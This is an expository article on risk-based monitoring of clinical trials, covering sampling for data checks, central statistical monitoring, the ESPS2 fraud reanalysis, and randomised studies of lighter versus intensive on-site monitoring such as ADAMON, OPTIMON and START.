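If a fraction *p* of the records is wrong, the chance that *n* records chosen independently at random are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of the records are wrong, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding an error. If 1% are wrong, it takes about 300. In general, a 95% chance requires roughly 3 divided by *p* checks.

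The number of checks matters much more than the percentage of the data they cover. If an error affects 1% of records, checking a tenth of the 400 walking distances (40 records) gives only a 33% chance of finding it. Checking a tenth of the 6,400 readings in the blood-pressure trial (640 records) gives a chance of over 99%. The formula somewhat understates the chance when the sample is a large part of the whole, because monitors do not check the same record twice. If exactly four of the 400 distances are wrong, 211 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

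The sponsor still has to choose *p*, based on how important the data are. A few random typing errors would hardly change the average distance, so the sponsor might accept a sample that would probably reveal a 5% error rate. Finding no errors in 59 records shows that a rate of 5% or more is unlikely, though there may still be some errors. Enrolling even one person without consent is serious, so the monitors check everyone's consent.

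The formula works only if the checks are independent. Suppose one of the 20 hospitals records every distance wrongly and the other 19 make no mistakes, so that 5% of all records are wrong. If the monitors choose 59 records at random from the whole trial, the formula still holds. If they save on travel by taking all 59 from three hospitals chosen at random, they have a 3 in 20, or 15%, chance of including the hospital with the errors. The FDA asks sponsors to explain why a sample is representative, which helps guard against this mistake.

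Independence also fails if every check misses the same error. If a hospital's walking course is shorter than its staff believe, the notes and the forms will agree, and comparing 300 records will be no better than comparing one. If monitors instead miss a random half of the errors in the records they check, the sponsor can replace *p* with *p*/2. At a 5% error rate, it then needs 119 checks rather than 59 to have the same chance of catching at least one error.

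### A serious risk that nobody listed

Suppose the diabetes drug sharply lowers blood pressure in men who also take a common prostate medicine. Five men, each enrolled at a different hospital, faint at home and break a bone. The doctors at each hospital see one fall in an elderly patient and attribute it to age. The team had listed low blood sugar as a risk but had not thought of this interaction.

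ICH expects sponsors to keep identifying risks throughout a trial and to adjust their controls when something unanticipated appears, and the FDA's 2023 advice on unforeseen risks is similar. E8(R1) adds that experts from outside the sponsor should be able to challenge the design. In this trial, one of them might have asked about prostate medicines. The sponsor's doctor could also notice five fractures among the adverse event reports and have someone compare the treatment groups. But that depends on the hospitals reporting the falls, and the records that Sheetz and colleagues studied suggest that some reports arrive only because a monitor has visited.

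The guidelines do not specify how much effort should go into looking for risks that are not on the list. Concentrating checks on known risks leaves fewer chances to find unknown ones. A sponsor could set aside time to read the complete notes of randomly chosen participants, though neither ICH nor the FDA requires it. Reading 59 of the 400 sets of notes would give about a 55% chance of including at least one of the five men, but the reader would still have to find a single fall more significant than the man's own doctor did.

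### A sponsor that rates its own risk low

The sponsor both assesses the risks and pays for the resulting checks. Managers who wanted to save money could describe the hospitals as experienced, rate uneven encouragement of walkers as unlikely, and cancel the visits at which monitors would have watched the test. They could also raise the limit on missing results from 24 to 48. Even if the true rate of missing results were 9%, three times the rate in earlier trials, the trial would have only about a 2% chance of exceeding the new limit.

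Regulators respond to this mainly by requiring records. The MHRA expects sponsors to keep evidence of who took part in the assessment, how they judged each risk and why they gave some risks low priority, and its inspectors may interview staff about the assessment. The standard template for tolerance limits that Kilaru and colleagues describe includes justifications for both the expected value and the limit, so the change to 48 would at least need an explanation. The MHRA also acknowledges the motive, warning that teams often put speed and financial milestones ahead of quality. It suggests that companies give staff performance goals that emphasise quality.

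These measures make a dishonest rating riskier for the sponsor, but they mostly take effect after the decision. The MHRA's 2022 guidance did not require sponsors to submit risk assessments to the agency or to an ethics committee. E6(R3) does not list them by name among the documents that ethics committees should review. The sponsor decides whether its own trial is notifiable and, under *Clinical trials for medicines*, must document why. The MHRA checks the claim within 14 days and can insist on a full review, but the criteria mostly concern the drug and its regulatory history, so the check would not reveal that the sponsor had cancelled the visits to watch the walking tests.

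ICH and the MHRA also do not specify how low a risk rating can be before it becomes unreasonable. Two honest teams could disagree about whether uneven encouragement is likely, and an inspector a year later may find it hard to tell whether a low rating was honestly optimistic or was chosen because it suited the sponsor. The trial's own data may not show which, because a sponsor that rates a risk low checks for it less and so finds fewer problems. Independent auditors or inspectors can check what the sponsor did not, if they select that trial.

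## Finding problems from central data

Sponsors compare hospitals' data centrally in two main ways. They track key risk indicators, which are measures chosen in advance, such as the rate of missing data at each hospital. They also use central statistical monitoring, which tests nearly every variable in the database for patterns that set one hospital apart from the rest. This can reveal some risks that nobody listed, provided they affect the data.

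### Key risk indicators

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2022), in *Does Central Monitoring Lead to Higher Quality?*, studied nine indicators that many sponsors use. Seven are rates: non-serious adverse events, missed assessments, visits outside the permitted dates, protocol deviations, entries that trigger an automatic query, early withdrawals, and people who fail screening. The other two are the number of days a site takes to enter data after a visit and to answer queries. The sponsor either fixes a threshold for each indicator or has software flag any site that differs significantly from the others.

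In one immunology trial, a site took an average of 32 days to enter data, compared with 5 days across the trial. A monitor raised the delay with the site's staff. By the time the sponsor's team closed the issue, the site was taking 4 days.

In a more serious example, one site in a cancer trial had reported no adverse events in 16 visits. The trial's average was almost 0.8 per visit, so the team would have expected about 12.8. If events occurred independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−12.8), or about 1 in 360,000. The true chance is higher because adverse events cluster in sicker patients, but the sponsor still had good reason to question the site. After the sponsor's team retrained the staff, the site began to report events, including some that had started before the sponsor noticed the gap. A site's reporting rate can show that it is probably leaving out many events,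 even if the sponsor cannot tell which ones.

Across 212 studies, the statistical score improved for 83% of the 2,027 flags by the time the teams closed them, but there was no comparison group. For adverse events, monitors usually could not confirm a problem with how the site collected reports, yet the rate moved towards the average at about 80% of sites. De Viron and colleagues attribute this change to the monitors' conversations making staff more alert. But a site that had few events by chance would have moved back towards the average anyway.

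### Testing every variable

All the sites in a trial follow the same protocol and fill in the same form, so their data should look alike apart from chance and real differences between their patients. Venet, Doffagne and colleagues argue in *A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials* (2012) that any variable may therefore help reveal a problem. Statisticians can compare sites' averages, the spread of their values, their missing entries, the correlations between measurements, the last digits of numbers, and the share of visits at weekends. Someone who invents data can make each value plausible but will struggle to reproduce all these patterns at once.

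In an eye-disease trial that Venet and colleagues describe, one patient's blood pressure was 130/80 at six visits in a row and 120/80 at the next three. The patient's breathing rate was 16 at all nine. Staff had apparently carried old values forward. A monitor comparing the form with the notes could easily have found no discrepancy, and a key risk indicator would have helped only if someone had thought to track blood pressure variation in an eye trial. Statistical tests showed that values at this centre varied far too little from visit to visit.

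A visitor can read handwritten documents, talk to staff, inspect equipment and see whether participants signed their consent forms, none of which is possible from the database.

| Problem | Monitor at the site | Key risk indicators | Statistical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff copy old blood pressures forward | May miss it, since the records agree | Miss it unless someone chose this measure | Can find unusually low variation |
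| Staff report too few adverse events | Can find events in the notes | Can find a low rate | Can find a low rate |
| A participant did not sign a consent form | Can find it | Miss it if the database shows consent | Miss it if the database shows consent |
| One hospital's cuff reads too high | Can find it by checking the cuff | Miss it unless someone chose this measure | Can find it if the error is large enough |

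Venet and colleagues also cite a review by UK Medical Research Council investigators of an HIV trial in Africa. Of the 268 problems that monitors found on visits, 76 had also been found in the central database. The reviewers thought that further central checks could have found another 179, and that only 13 (5%) required a visit. However, they made this judgement in hindsight, when they already knew what the checks should look for.

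### From hundreds of p-values to one score

CluePoints, a Belgian company, sells software that combines all these comparisons into one data inconsistency score for each site. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

The software first applies between one and eight tests to each variable, comparing every site with all sites. It uses mixed-effects models, which allow for the fact that hospitals ordinarily differ from one another. In the version for averages that Desmet, Venet and colleagues developed, a site's distance from the overall average is divided by

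√(σ_s² + σ_ε²/n)

where σ_s is the ordinary variation between sites, σ_ε is the variation between patients within a site, and n is the number of patients at the site.

Suppose one of the 40 hospitals in the blood-pressure trial uses a cuff that is too small, so its 20 participants average 152 when the trial's average is 140. Patients within a hospital vary with a standard deviation of 15, and hospital averages with a standard deviation of 4. The standard deviation for this hospital's average is therefore √(16 + 225/20), or about 5.2, which puts the hospital 12/5.2 = 2.3 standard deviations from the trial's average. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing is wrong, is about 0.02. A test that ignored the ordinary variation between hospitals would give about 0.0003, and would flag many hospitals whose patients simply differ. With only five participants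 at the hospital, the mixed-effects p-value would be 0.12 and the cuff would probably go unnoticed.

The software then combines the p-values for each site, of which there are typically at least 500. It takes their geometric mean, giving less weight to tests that largely repeat one another. Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, give a simplified formula for site *i*:

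G_i = exp(Σ w_j ln p_ij / Σ w_j)

where p_ij is the p-value of test *j* at that site and w_j is the test's weight.

This mean, G, has to be converted into a p-value. If an ordinary site had 500 independent tests with equal weights, G would be about 0.37 and would fall below 0.34 only about 5% of the time, so a G of 0.34 would correspond to a p-value of about 0.05. Real tests overlap, so the software uses resampling to work out how unusual the site's mean is, which gives an overall p-value, P. The data inconsistency score is −log₁₀(P). The software flags sites that score above 1.3, which corresponds to a P below 0.05.

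The threshold does not depend on the number of sites. In a trial with 60 sites and nothing wrong at any of them, about three would cross it by chance. CluePoints' researchers accept this because they would rather flag too many sites than too few.

But averaging can hide a single extreme result. Among 500 equally weighted tests, one p-value of 0.0001 moves the average by only about a third of its ordinary chance variation, so one bad cuff would hardly change the hospital's score. The software therefore also raises a signal when an individual test is significant. In *Detection of atypical data in multicenter clinical trials using unsupervised statistical monitoring*, Trotta, Kabeya and colleagues (2019) found that using the score and the individual tests together generally caught slightly more of the altered sites but also raised slightly more false alarms.

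The study team then reviews each signal and closes it at once if the explanation is harmless. Otherwise, the team investigates and closes the signal when the site has dealt with the problem. The team also closes a signal if the site can no longer deal with the problem, for instance because it has left the trial, so a closed signal does not always mean that an error was corrected.

In de Viron and colleagues' worked example, a site reaches a score of 1.57 in month 8, a P value of about 0.027. The team opens three signals. Six months later it has closed all three, and the score is 1.04, a P value of about 0.09. The improvement is (1.57 − 1.04)/1.57, or 34%. Because the score is a logarithm, a 34% improvement does not mean that a third of the errors have gone.

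A score can even rise while the data improve. In a gastroenterology trial, one site's score rose from 1.6 to 3.31. The team had closed 15 of the site's 19 signals without an investigation because its patients were unusually ill and its country had special protocol requirements. The team investigated the other four, which concerned missing data and unreported adverse events. Three of these improved as the site supplied the missing data and reported more events, but its patients remained unusual and its score kept rising.

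### The ESPS2 stroke trial

The best-known test of the score used a trial with a proven fraud. The Second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2) tested aspirin and dipyridamole, another anti-clotting drug, in people who had recently had a stroke or a brief stroke-like attack. It ran from 1989 to 1995 and enrolled 7,040 patients at 60 centres in 13 countries. Centre 2013 accounted for 438 of them. Most were real patients with the right kind of disease, but they never received the trial drugs.

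The organisers thought misconduct was possible early in recruitment. Venet and colleagues quote them as saying that neither intensive monitoring nor an external audit could settle the question. The evidence that settled it came from the centre's blood samples, in which the drug concentrations did not fit the prescribed doses. The samples turned out to be mixtures of blood from a few individuals. The organisers excluded the centre, which made no material difference to the trial's result, and a court later convicted the investigator.

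de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, reanalysed the old database in 2020. The analysts did not know which centre had committed the fraud or what it had done. They ran 838 tests on each centre, and five centres scored above 1.3.

The fraudulent centre had the second-highest score, 4.14. It had reported only serious adverse events, its blood pressures and laboratory results hardly varied, and its patients seemed to take their capsules very regularly. The highest-scoring centre, at 5.0, had done nothing wrong. Its 113 patients were older and sicker than those elsewhere, which explained all the discrepancies. The remaining three centres scored between 1.46 and 1.55. They may have had real problems, but chance alone would produce about three such scores among 60 centres.

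The team then repeated the analysis on earlier and earlier versions of the data, until the fraudulent centre no longer stood out.

| Date | Patients at the centre | Score in the reanalysis | What the organisers did at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | 163 | 1.15 (not flagged) | |
| May 1991 | 205 | 1.73 (ranked fourth) | |
| February 1992 | 284 | 2.88 (ranked second) | |
| June 1992 | | | Assessed the centre's data statistically in detail |
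| December 1992 | 391 | 4.27 (ranked second) | |
| January 1993 | | | Audited the centre because of their suspicions |
| June 1993 | | | Confirmed the fraud from blood samples and excluded the centre |

The software could have flagged the centre in May 1991, using the first 25% of the centre's data. That was 13 months before the organisers' statistical assessment and 25 months before they confirmed the fraud. The centre enrolled another 233 patients after May 1991.

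An earlier flag would not have prevented all of those enrolments, because the organisers needed a year to go from the statistical assessment to proof. They were also already suspicious, and ranking the centre fourth, with a score of 1.73, would not have settled whether there was fraud. The reanalysis also benefited from clean data, whereas a team monitoring a live trial would have had to distinguish the fraud from uncorrected typing errors.

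Finding the fraud does not seem to have required elaborate software. In *A computationally simple central monitoring procedure, effectively applied to empirical trial data*, van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues (2017) used only data from the start of each patient's participation. They ran seven analyses, each of which flags about 10% of centres, and treated a centre as potentially fraudulent if at least three analyses flagged it. If the analyses were independent, an ordinary centre would have a 2.6% chance of being flagged by at least three. They repeated the procedure as data accumulated, and it identified the fraudulent centre in most runs. They called for tests on other trials with known fraud, since a method that works on one case may not work on others.

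### Whether acting on the flags improves the data

The largest study of what happens after a flag, published by de Viron and colleagues in 2024, covers 1,111 flagged sites in 159 trials. The trial teams had investigated at least one signal at every site. By the time they closed the signals, the score had fallen at 83% of the sites, and 64% of them were back below 1.3.

Some of this would have happened without any investigation. A site exceeds the threshold partly because of real peculiarities in its data and partly by chance, so its score tends to fall later even if nobody intervenes, an effect called regression to the mean. To estimate the size of this effect, the researchers calculated what the scores would have been in two old trials that had used no central monitoring. In those trials, 43 sites exceeded 1.3 at some point, and the score later fell at 24 of them (56%).

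The gap between 83% (95% confidence interval 80% to 85%) and 56% (41% to 70%) is probably too large to be due to chance. But 35 of the 43 comparison sites came from a single trial, and the two groups differ in ways that favour the software.

One difference is that, in the 159 trials, the researchers left out sites where the team had looked at every signal and decided that none needed investigating. Many of those sites presumably had unusual patients, like the top-scoring centre in ESPS2, and their scores would have stayed high. Nobody screened the comparison sites this way, so sites with unusual patients stayed in that group.

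Timing also affects the comparison. In the monitored trials, the team decided when to close a signal and could wait until the figures looked better. For the comparison sites, the researchers had to use the score at the end of the trial. By then, more data would have made any lasting anomaly statistically clearer, as happened at the fraudulent stroke centre, whose score rose from 1.73 to over 4.

Four of the five researchers work for CluePoints, and the fifth holds stock in the company. They disclose this, and they advise caution because the comparison was small and not randomised. Some investigations did correct real errors, such as a data entry error that had produced a strangely high rate of response to treatment at one site in a skin-disease trial. So some of the 27-point gap is probably a real effect, but there is no good way to tell how much. The study also measured outcomes only at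 flagged sites, so it doesn't show how many problems the software missed.

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial protocols, makes the stronger claim that central statistical monitoring "has been shown to improve multiple indicators of data quality". A comparison with two old trials is too weak to support that claim, at least for the data inconsistency score.

### Errors that many sites share

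All of these methods look for sites that differ from the others, so they need enough comparable sites. In their 2021 paper on ESPS2, de Viron and colleagues advise using the score only in trials with at least five sites. They also warn that the tests may miss an error that affects more than about 20% of the data, such as when many sites misunderstand the protocol in the same way.

Suppose ten of the 40 hospitals in the blood-pressure trial bought cuffs from a faulty batch that reads 12 too high. The trial's average rises by 3, so each of the ten is only 9 above it. The model also treats much of the difference between the two groups of hospitals as ordinary variation. The p-value for each faulty hospital rises from about 0.02 to about 0.2, and nobody investigates. If 30 hospitals had the faulty cuffs, the ten with accurate ones would be furthest from the average. If all 40 had them, comparing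 the hospitals would not reveal the fault.

Sponsors can partly overcome this by comparing groups of sites. In one trial that Venet and colleagues describe, several sites in the same country had averages that differed from those of other sites. None stood out very strongly, because so many shared the problem, but together they formed an obvious cluster. Inspectors visited and found that all of these sites were using equipment from the same miscalibrated lot.

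Another way is to compare the data with what the planners expected or with earlier measurements. In a psychiatric trial, patients could take part only if their score on a rating scale was below 20. The planners had expected about half to qualify, but two-thirds did. The scores that investigators recorded just before the eligibility decision were lower than those at entry, which suggests that they were rounding scores down so that patients would qualify. Comparing centres with one another would not have revealed this if investigators everywhere were doing it.

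### How often a flag is right

A sponsor that wants to visit only flagged sites needs to know how many problem sites the method flags and how many good sites it flags by mistake. Trotta and colleagues tested this by altering real data from a Japanese stomach-cancer trial and giving them to a team that did not know which sites had changed. In every scenario, the software correctly left more than 93% of the unaltered sites unflagged. It performed satisfactorily when one or a few sites had altered data. However, several of the researchers worked for CluePoints.

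Niangoran, Journot and colleagues (2023), who had no declared commercial interest, ran a simulation in *Performance of four centralized statistical monitoring methods for early detection*. In their basic scenario, one of ten centres had an average that was too high. The mixed-effects method of Desmet and colleagues caught this centre 81% of the time when its average was 40% too high, 54% of the time when it was 30% too high, and only 7% of the time when it was 10% too high. A simple test comparing one centre's average with the rest caught the 10% shift 69% of the time, but it wrongly flagged more than half of the normal centres, which would make it useless in practice. The mixed-effects method became less sensitive when one or two other centres were also abnormal.

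A faulty blood pressure cuff that reads 140 as 152 raises the average by about 9%. How easily the error stands out depends on its size and on how much hospitals normally vary, so small errors that matter clinically are hard to detect. Niangoran and colleagues point out that a measurement error is unlikely to move a centre's average weight or haemoglobin by 50%. They recommend using these methods alongside conventional monitoring, not instead of it.

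There is less evidence from real trials. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 reports on ways of using central data to identify problem sites. Twenty-one included some test of whether the method worked, but nine of these gave no information on whether the flagged sites really had problems. Only eight reports gave enough information to calculate any measure of accuracy.

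Seven reports gave a figure for sensitivity, the share of problem sites that the method flags, and only one reached 90% in any scenario. The methods looked better at clearing sites. Six reports gave the share of unflagged sites that were free of problems, and in five of them it was at least 90%. The reviewers thought this might reassure people who worry about making fewer visits, but a high share is easy to reach when problems are rare. If 5 of 100 sites have a problem, a method that flags no sites is still right about 95% of the sites it clears.

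Desmet and colleagues got the best overall results, using data on vital signs. Their method flagged 10 of 12 abnormal sites and only 2 of 206 normal ones, although it was unclear how the abnormal sites had been identified. Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method had yet proved reliable enough for wider adoption. They added that site visits are an imperfect standard for judging these methods, because visitors miss problems too.

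Many flags have an innocent explanation. In *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, a study of an antibiotic at 253 sites, researchers telephoned the 14 sites with the highest fraud scores. Ten gave plausible answers and had their source data available. Two refused to be interviewed, and two could not dispel the suspicion, in some cases because they did not have the patients' files to hand. The researchers excluded those four sites and their 135 patients, although they had not proved fraud at any of them.

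More recent work has produced new methods faster than tests of them. The 2025 review by Fronc and colleagues covers 24 papers published between 2012 and 2022, but does not address whether statistical monitoring works better than site visits. Of the 13 papers on established methods, only three used unaltered data from a trial with known fraud, and two of those three used ESPS2. *Flexible outlier detection in multicenter clinical trials* (Rigdon, Saldana and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that flags unusual values by participant and by site for the sites to verify. *Quantifying Eligibility Pattern Shifts* combines several measures of enrolment into a single risk score, using statistics that can detect differences between sites that a comparison of averages would miss.

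To find out what the flags miss, researchers would also have to visit unflagged sites and search them just as hard for problems. Of the 21 assessments that Cragg and colleagues found, only TEMPER's test of triggered visits was a controlled study designed in advance to show whether central data lead monitors to the worst sites.

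## What trials of lighter monitoring found

Researchers have also tested how much monitoring hospitals need, usually by monitoring some sites in a trial intensively and others more lightly.

Lighter monitoring could be as good as intensive monitoring in three senses. Monitors might find as many errors. They might find fewer but leave no more uncorrected when the trial ends, because many errors cannot be corrected anyway. Or they might leave more errors uncorrected without changing the trial's conclusion about the drug. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

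### Errors still uncorrected at the end

The ADAMON study tested whether lighter monitoring leaves more serious violations uncorrected. As Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues report in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017), it covered 11 academic trials of treatments for conditions ranging from brain tumours to broken wrists. Under the team's scheme, each trial falls into one of three risk classes, which determine how light its monitoring can be.

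| Class | Which trials | Lighter monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| K1, high risk | Treatment much riskier than standard care, or somewhat riskier with other risk factors present | Almost as extensive as intensive monitoring |
| K2, intermediate | Trials that fit neither K1 nor K3 | A visit after the first one or two patients, then usually at least one a year, or three at sites with noticeable problems; monitors verify key data for at least 20% of patients, or 50% at problem sites |
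| K3, low risk | Treatment about as risky as standard care, no other risk factors, simple and robust procedures | One visit to each site; monitors verify key data for at least 20% of the patients recruited so far |

Even in K2 and K3, monitors confirmed that every patient recruited by the time of the visit existed and had consented. They could also make extra visits if central checks revealed a problem.

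The team randomised 213 sites rather than individual patients, because a monitor who retrains a site's staff affects every patient there. At 104 sites, monitoring was intensive, and monitors verified all the data for every patient. The other 109 received the lighter monitoring for their trial's class. Intensive monitoring took 2.1 times as many visits per patient and 2.7 times as many hours on site.

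Auditors from outside the trials then examined the files of 1,618 patients at 156 sites. They usually worked in pairs and did not know how a site had been monitored. They looked for major violations in five areas: consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of the endpoint, and reporting of serious adverse events. They counted a violation only if it remained uncorrected at the time of the audit. They found at least one such violation for 64.2% of patients under intensive monitoring and 59.2% of patients under lighter monitoring.

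ADAMON was a non-inferiority study, in which researchers set a margin in advance, the largest disadvantage they would accept in the cheaper option. The option passes only if the whole confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, stays within that margin. By contrast, an ordinary trial tests for a difference, and one that finds none may simply have been too small to detect it.

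The ADAMON team set its margin at 0.60 on the logit scale, which converts a proportion *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An increase of that size multiplies the odds of a major violation by e^0.60, or 1.82. The team expected violations in about 7% of patients, so the margin allowed a rise to 12%. The estimated effect of lighter monitoring was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. Lighter monitoring passed because the upper end of that interval was well below the margin.

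Violations were far more common than expected, which makes the margin look generous. An increase of 0.60 would raise a violation rate of 64% to 77%. But the confidence interval rules out much of that range. An effect of 0.33 adds at most 8.2 percentage points, a maximum reached when the starting rate is about 50%.

The mix of trials in each group distorts the raw percentages, which seem to favour lighter monitoring by five points. Violations affected 18% of patients in one trial and 99% in another, and the two groups drew different numbers of patients from each. One trial with relatively few violations supplied 212 patients to the lighter group and only 107 to the intensive group, which lowered the lighter group's overall rate. Without that trial, the rates would be 70.1% and 68.5%.

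Patients at the same hospital also share staff and tend to have the same problems, so 1,618 of them provide less information than 1,618 unrelated people would. A simple test that ignored both complications would give a p-value of about 0.04, suggesting that lighter monitoring prevents violations. The apparent benefit almost disappeared in the team's model, which compared sites within each trial and allowed for differences between hospitals.

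A French study called OPTIMON had a similar design but a less favourable result. Klatte (2022) describes it in detail in *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency*, although its researchers had by then presented it only in an abstract and at conferences. It covered 759 participants at 68 sites in 22 studies, 15 of which were randomised trials. Major violations remained for 40% of participants under lighter monitoring and 34% under intensive monitoring. The researchers estimated a relative difference of 8% in favour of intensive monitoring, with an upper confidence limit of 22%. That limit exceeded their 11% margin, so they could not show that lighter monitoring was non-inferior. The estimate was also too imprecise to show that lighter monitoring was worse.

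Klatte led a 2021 review of such experiments for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. The review, *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, combined ADAMON and OPTIMON and found a risk ratio of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33) for major violations under lighter monitoring compared with intensive monitoring. If major violations remained for 50% of patients under intensive monitoring, they might remain for between about 41% and 67% under lighter monitoring.

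Cochrane concludes with moderate certainty that lighter monitoring is not inferior. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such a wide confidence interval, and Klatte acknowledges that formally demonstrating non-inferiority would need more studies. ADAMON alone supports the claim better than the pooled figure does, but only for academic trials of low or intermediate risk.

### Unreported events and high-risk trials

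In ADAMON's main measure, a patient with a misdated consent form counts the same as a patient with an unreported heart attack. Two groups of hospitals could therefore have equal totals even if one group's problems were more dangerous.

There is some sign of this in the reporting of serious adverse events. At intensively monitored sites, auditors found 128 events that staff had reported late or not at all, and 23 of these (18%) had gone unreported. At sites with lighter monitoring, 50 of 162 such events (31%) had gone unreported. That is 3.0 unreported events per 100 audited patients under intensive monitoring and 5.8 under lighter monitoring, while late reports were about equally common. These are raw figures, so the mix of trials may explain part of the gap. But they fit the records Sheetz and colleagues studied, in which adverse event reports often followed a monitor's visit. Brosteanu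 and colleagues also think that monitoring turned some unreported events into late reports.

OPTIMON's results varied by kind of error. Major eligibility violations remained for 12% of participants under lighter monitoring and 6% under intensive monitoring. Fewer visits could plausibly leave more of these errors, because a monitor may have to read much of a participant's medical notes to confirm eligibility. Consent violations were less common under lighter monitoring (7%) than under intensive monitoring (10%). In the lighter monitoring group, staff checked consent forms remotely using a special procedure, which Klatte credits with catching 80% of the faults. Sponsors may therefore be able to replace some on-site checks with better central ones, but they need to do so separately for each kind of error.

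Neither study tested lighter monitoring in the riskiest trials. ADAMON excluded K1 trials because its scheme prescribes nearly full monitoring for them, leaving little to compare. OPTIMON excluded the highest of its four risk levels. The blood-pressure trial might well fall into K1 because it tests a new drug. If so, its sponsor could not cite ADAMON as evidence that one visit a year is enough. An unreported serious adverse event would also matter more in that trial than in one of a familiar treatment.

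A trial's risk class may also be a poor guide to how many mistakes its staff will make. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* (von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues, 2017) examined 43 studies that the University Hospital in Basel had monitored with a version of the ADAMON scheme. Studies in the highest risk class tended to have fewer findings than the others. So did studies with experienced staff or an electronic database, factors that affected the length of visits but not the risk class. The researchers judged these patterns from graphs and had no comparison group, so the evidence is weak. But it makes sense that an experienced team testing a dangerous drug might make few errors, each with serious consequences, while a team testing a harmless drug might make many trivial ones.

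### Why more visits made so little difference

More than twice as much monitoring left about as many violations, perhaps because monitors were not teaching staff to avoid mistakes. If they had been, patients who joined a site later should have had fewer violations than those who joined earlier. Brosteanu and colleagues found no consistent trend of this kind under either strategy.

Monitors did correct some problems after they occurred. Consent was the only area where the team could match monitors' reports with the audits, and auditors no longer found 298 of the 432 consent problems that monitors had reported. But monitors checked consent for nearly every participant under both strategies, so intensive monitoring had little advantage there. Many other violations cannot be corrected afterwards, such as a missed blood count before a round of chemotherapy or an endpoint measured a month late.

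The researchers put much of the blame on the protocols. The auditors found 227 cases in which staff had ignored a rule about changing a patient's treatment, and 166 in which staff had missed the measurement that would show whether such a rule applied, or had taken it too late. Another 89 findings came from complicated rules about which other medicines patients could take, mostly in a single trial. Some rules were ambiguous, and others conflicted with how the hospitals normally worked. In some trials the monitors reported problems, but the sponsor did not respond firmly enough to fix them.

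Not all of these violations mattered much. Of the 292 consent findings, 180 concerned the date beside the patient's signature, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone had joined a trial without knowing it. The auditors applied the protocols' wording strictly, though with fairly liberal tolerance limits, so they recorded some violations that broke a rule without defeating its purpose. A sponsor could probably prevent more violations by simplifying the protocol than by paying for extra monitoring visits, although ADAMON did not test this.

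### Errors that monitors find

Monitors find fewer errors in total under lighter monitoring. In ADAMON, they reported problems for 61.6% of the audited patients under intensive monitoring and 33.3% under lighter monitoring, but they had checked far fewer patients in the lighter group. Among patients whose data they had checked in all five areas, the rates were similar, at 62.0% and 64.1%. The sponsor could therefore learn how common problems were from a sample, even though many individual problems remained undiscovered.

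Another experiment tested what a sponsor loses by making no routine visits. Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues describe it in *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (2020). It was part of START, a 34-country trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. All 196 sites had central monitoring, and their own staff carried out local checks twice a year. The researchers randomised 99 of the sites to receive an annual visit as well.

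At the visited sites, 134 of 2,107 participants (6.4%) had a major problem on record, compared with 85 of 2,264 (3.8%) at the other sites. The odds ratio was 1.7 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.7).

A higher figure means something different in START than in ADAMON. ADAMON's auditors searched equally hard in both groups, so more findings would have meant that more violations remained. In START, no independent auditor searched both groups afterwards, so the figures depend on how hard people looked. The unvisited sites probably had similar problems that nobody found. If they had them at the same 6.4% rate, problems affecting about 59 participants went undetected.

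| Problem on record in START | Participants at visited sites | Participants at unvisited sites |
|---|---|---|
| Consent violation | 56 | 41 |
| Ineligible for the trial | 12 | 1 |
| Primary endpoint reported over six months late | 23 | 16 |
| Other serious event reported over six months late | 34 | 19 |

The eligibility figures differ most, as they did in OPTIMON. Even so, 12 ineligible people among 2,107 could hardly have changed the trial's result. The most common consent violation was a missing signature page from the latest form. When coordinators followed up the consent cases, they found no participant without proper consent. Nobody found any falsified data.

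The visits cost a lot for what they found. Klatte reports 16,599 hours of work at $75 an hour plus $790,467 for travel, which comes to $2,035,392, or about $4,300 for each of the 469 visits. If the visited sites had detected problems at only the 3.8% rate, they would have found about 55 fewer affected participants, so finding each additional one cost about $37,000. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits were of limited value to START. This is reasonable for a trial with good central monitoring and local checks, but it does not show that a sponsor with neither could do without visits.

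Sponsors can also keep visiting but verify fewer entries. A French study called MONITORING compared two ways of checking the same forms, using records from 126 participants in six trials. Monitors verified everything in one version and only key data, such as consent, eligibility, the primary endpoint and serious adverse events, in the other. Data managers then ran the same checks on both versions. Klatte reports that the final databases differed in 1.47% of all entries and 0.78% of key entries. The researchers counted every difference as an error left by targeted checking, because they assumed that full verification was error-free. But monitors had verified the key data in both versions, so some of the 0.78% may reflect inconsistent checking. The results may also have been biased the other way, because a monitor checking key data could notice and correct a mistake elsewhere on the form.

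Targeted checking cut the monitors' time from 317 hours to 140 and saved €5,841. However, it left data managers and hospital staff with 587 more queries to resolve, which cost €8,922, so it cost €3,081 more overall. The estimate assumes that each query takes half an hour, and staff might become faster with practice. Still, fewer hours on site may not make a trial cheaper. The savings reported in ADAMON and OPTIMON leave out any extra work at the coordinating centres.

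### Choosing which sites to visit

A sponsor that cannot visit every site needs a way to pick out the bad ones. In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) tested whether triggers could do this by running the TEMPER study in three large British cancer trials that already used them to plan visits. The triggers included too many missing forms, slow answers to queries, protocol deviations, and general concern among the trial's staff, and each one added to a site's score.

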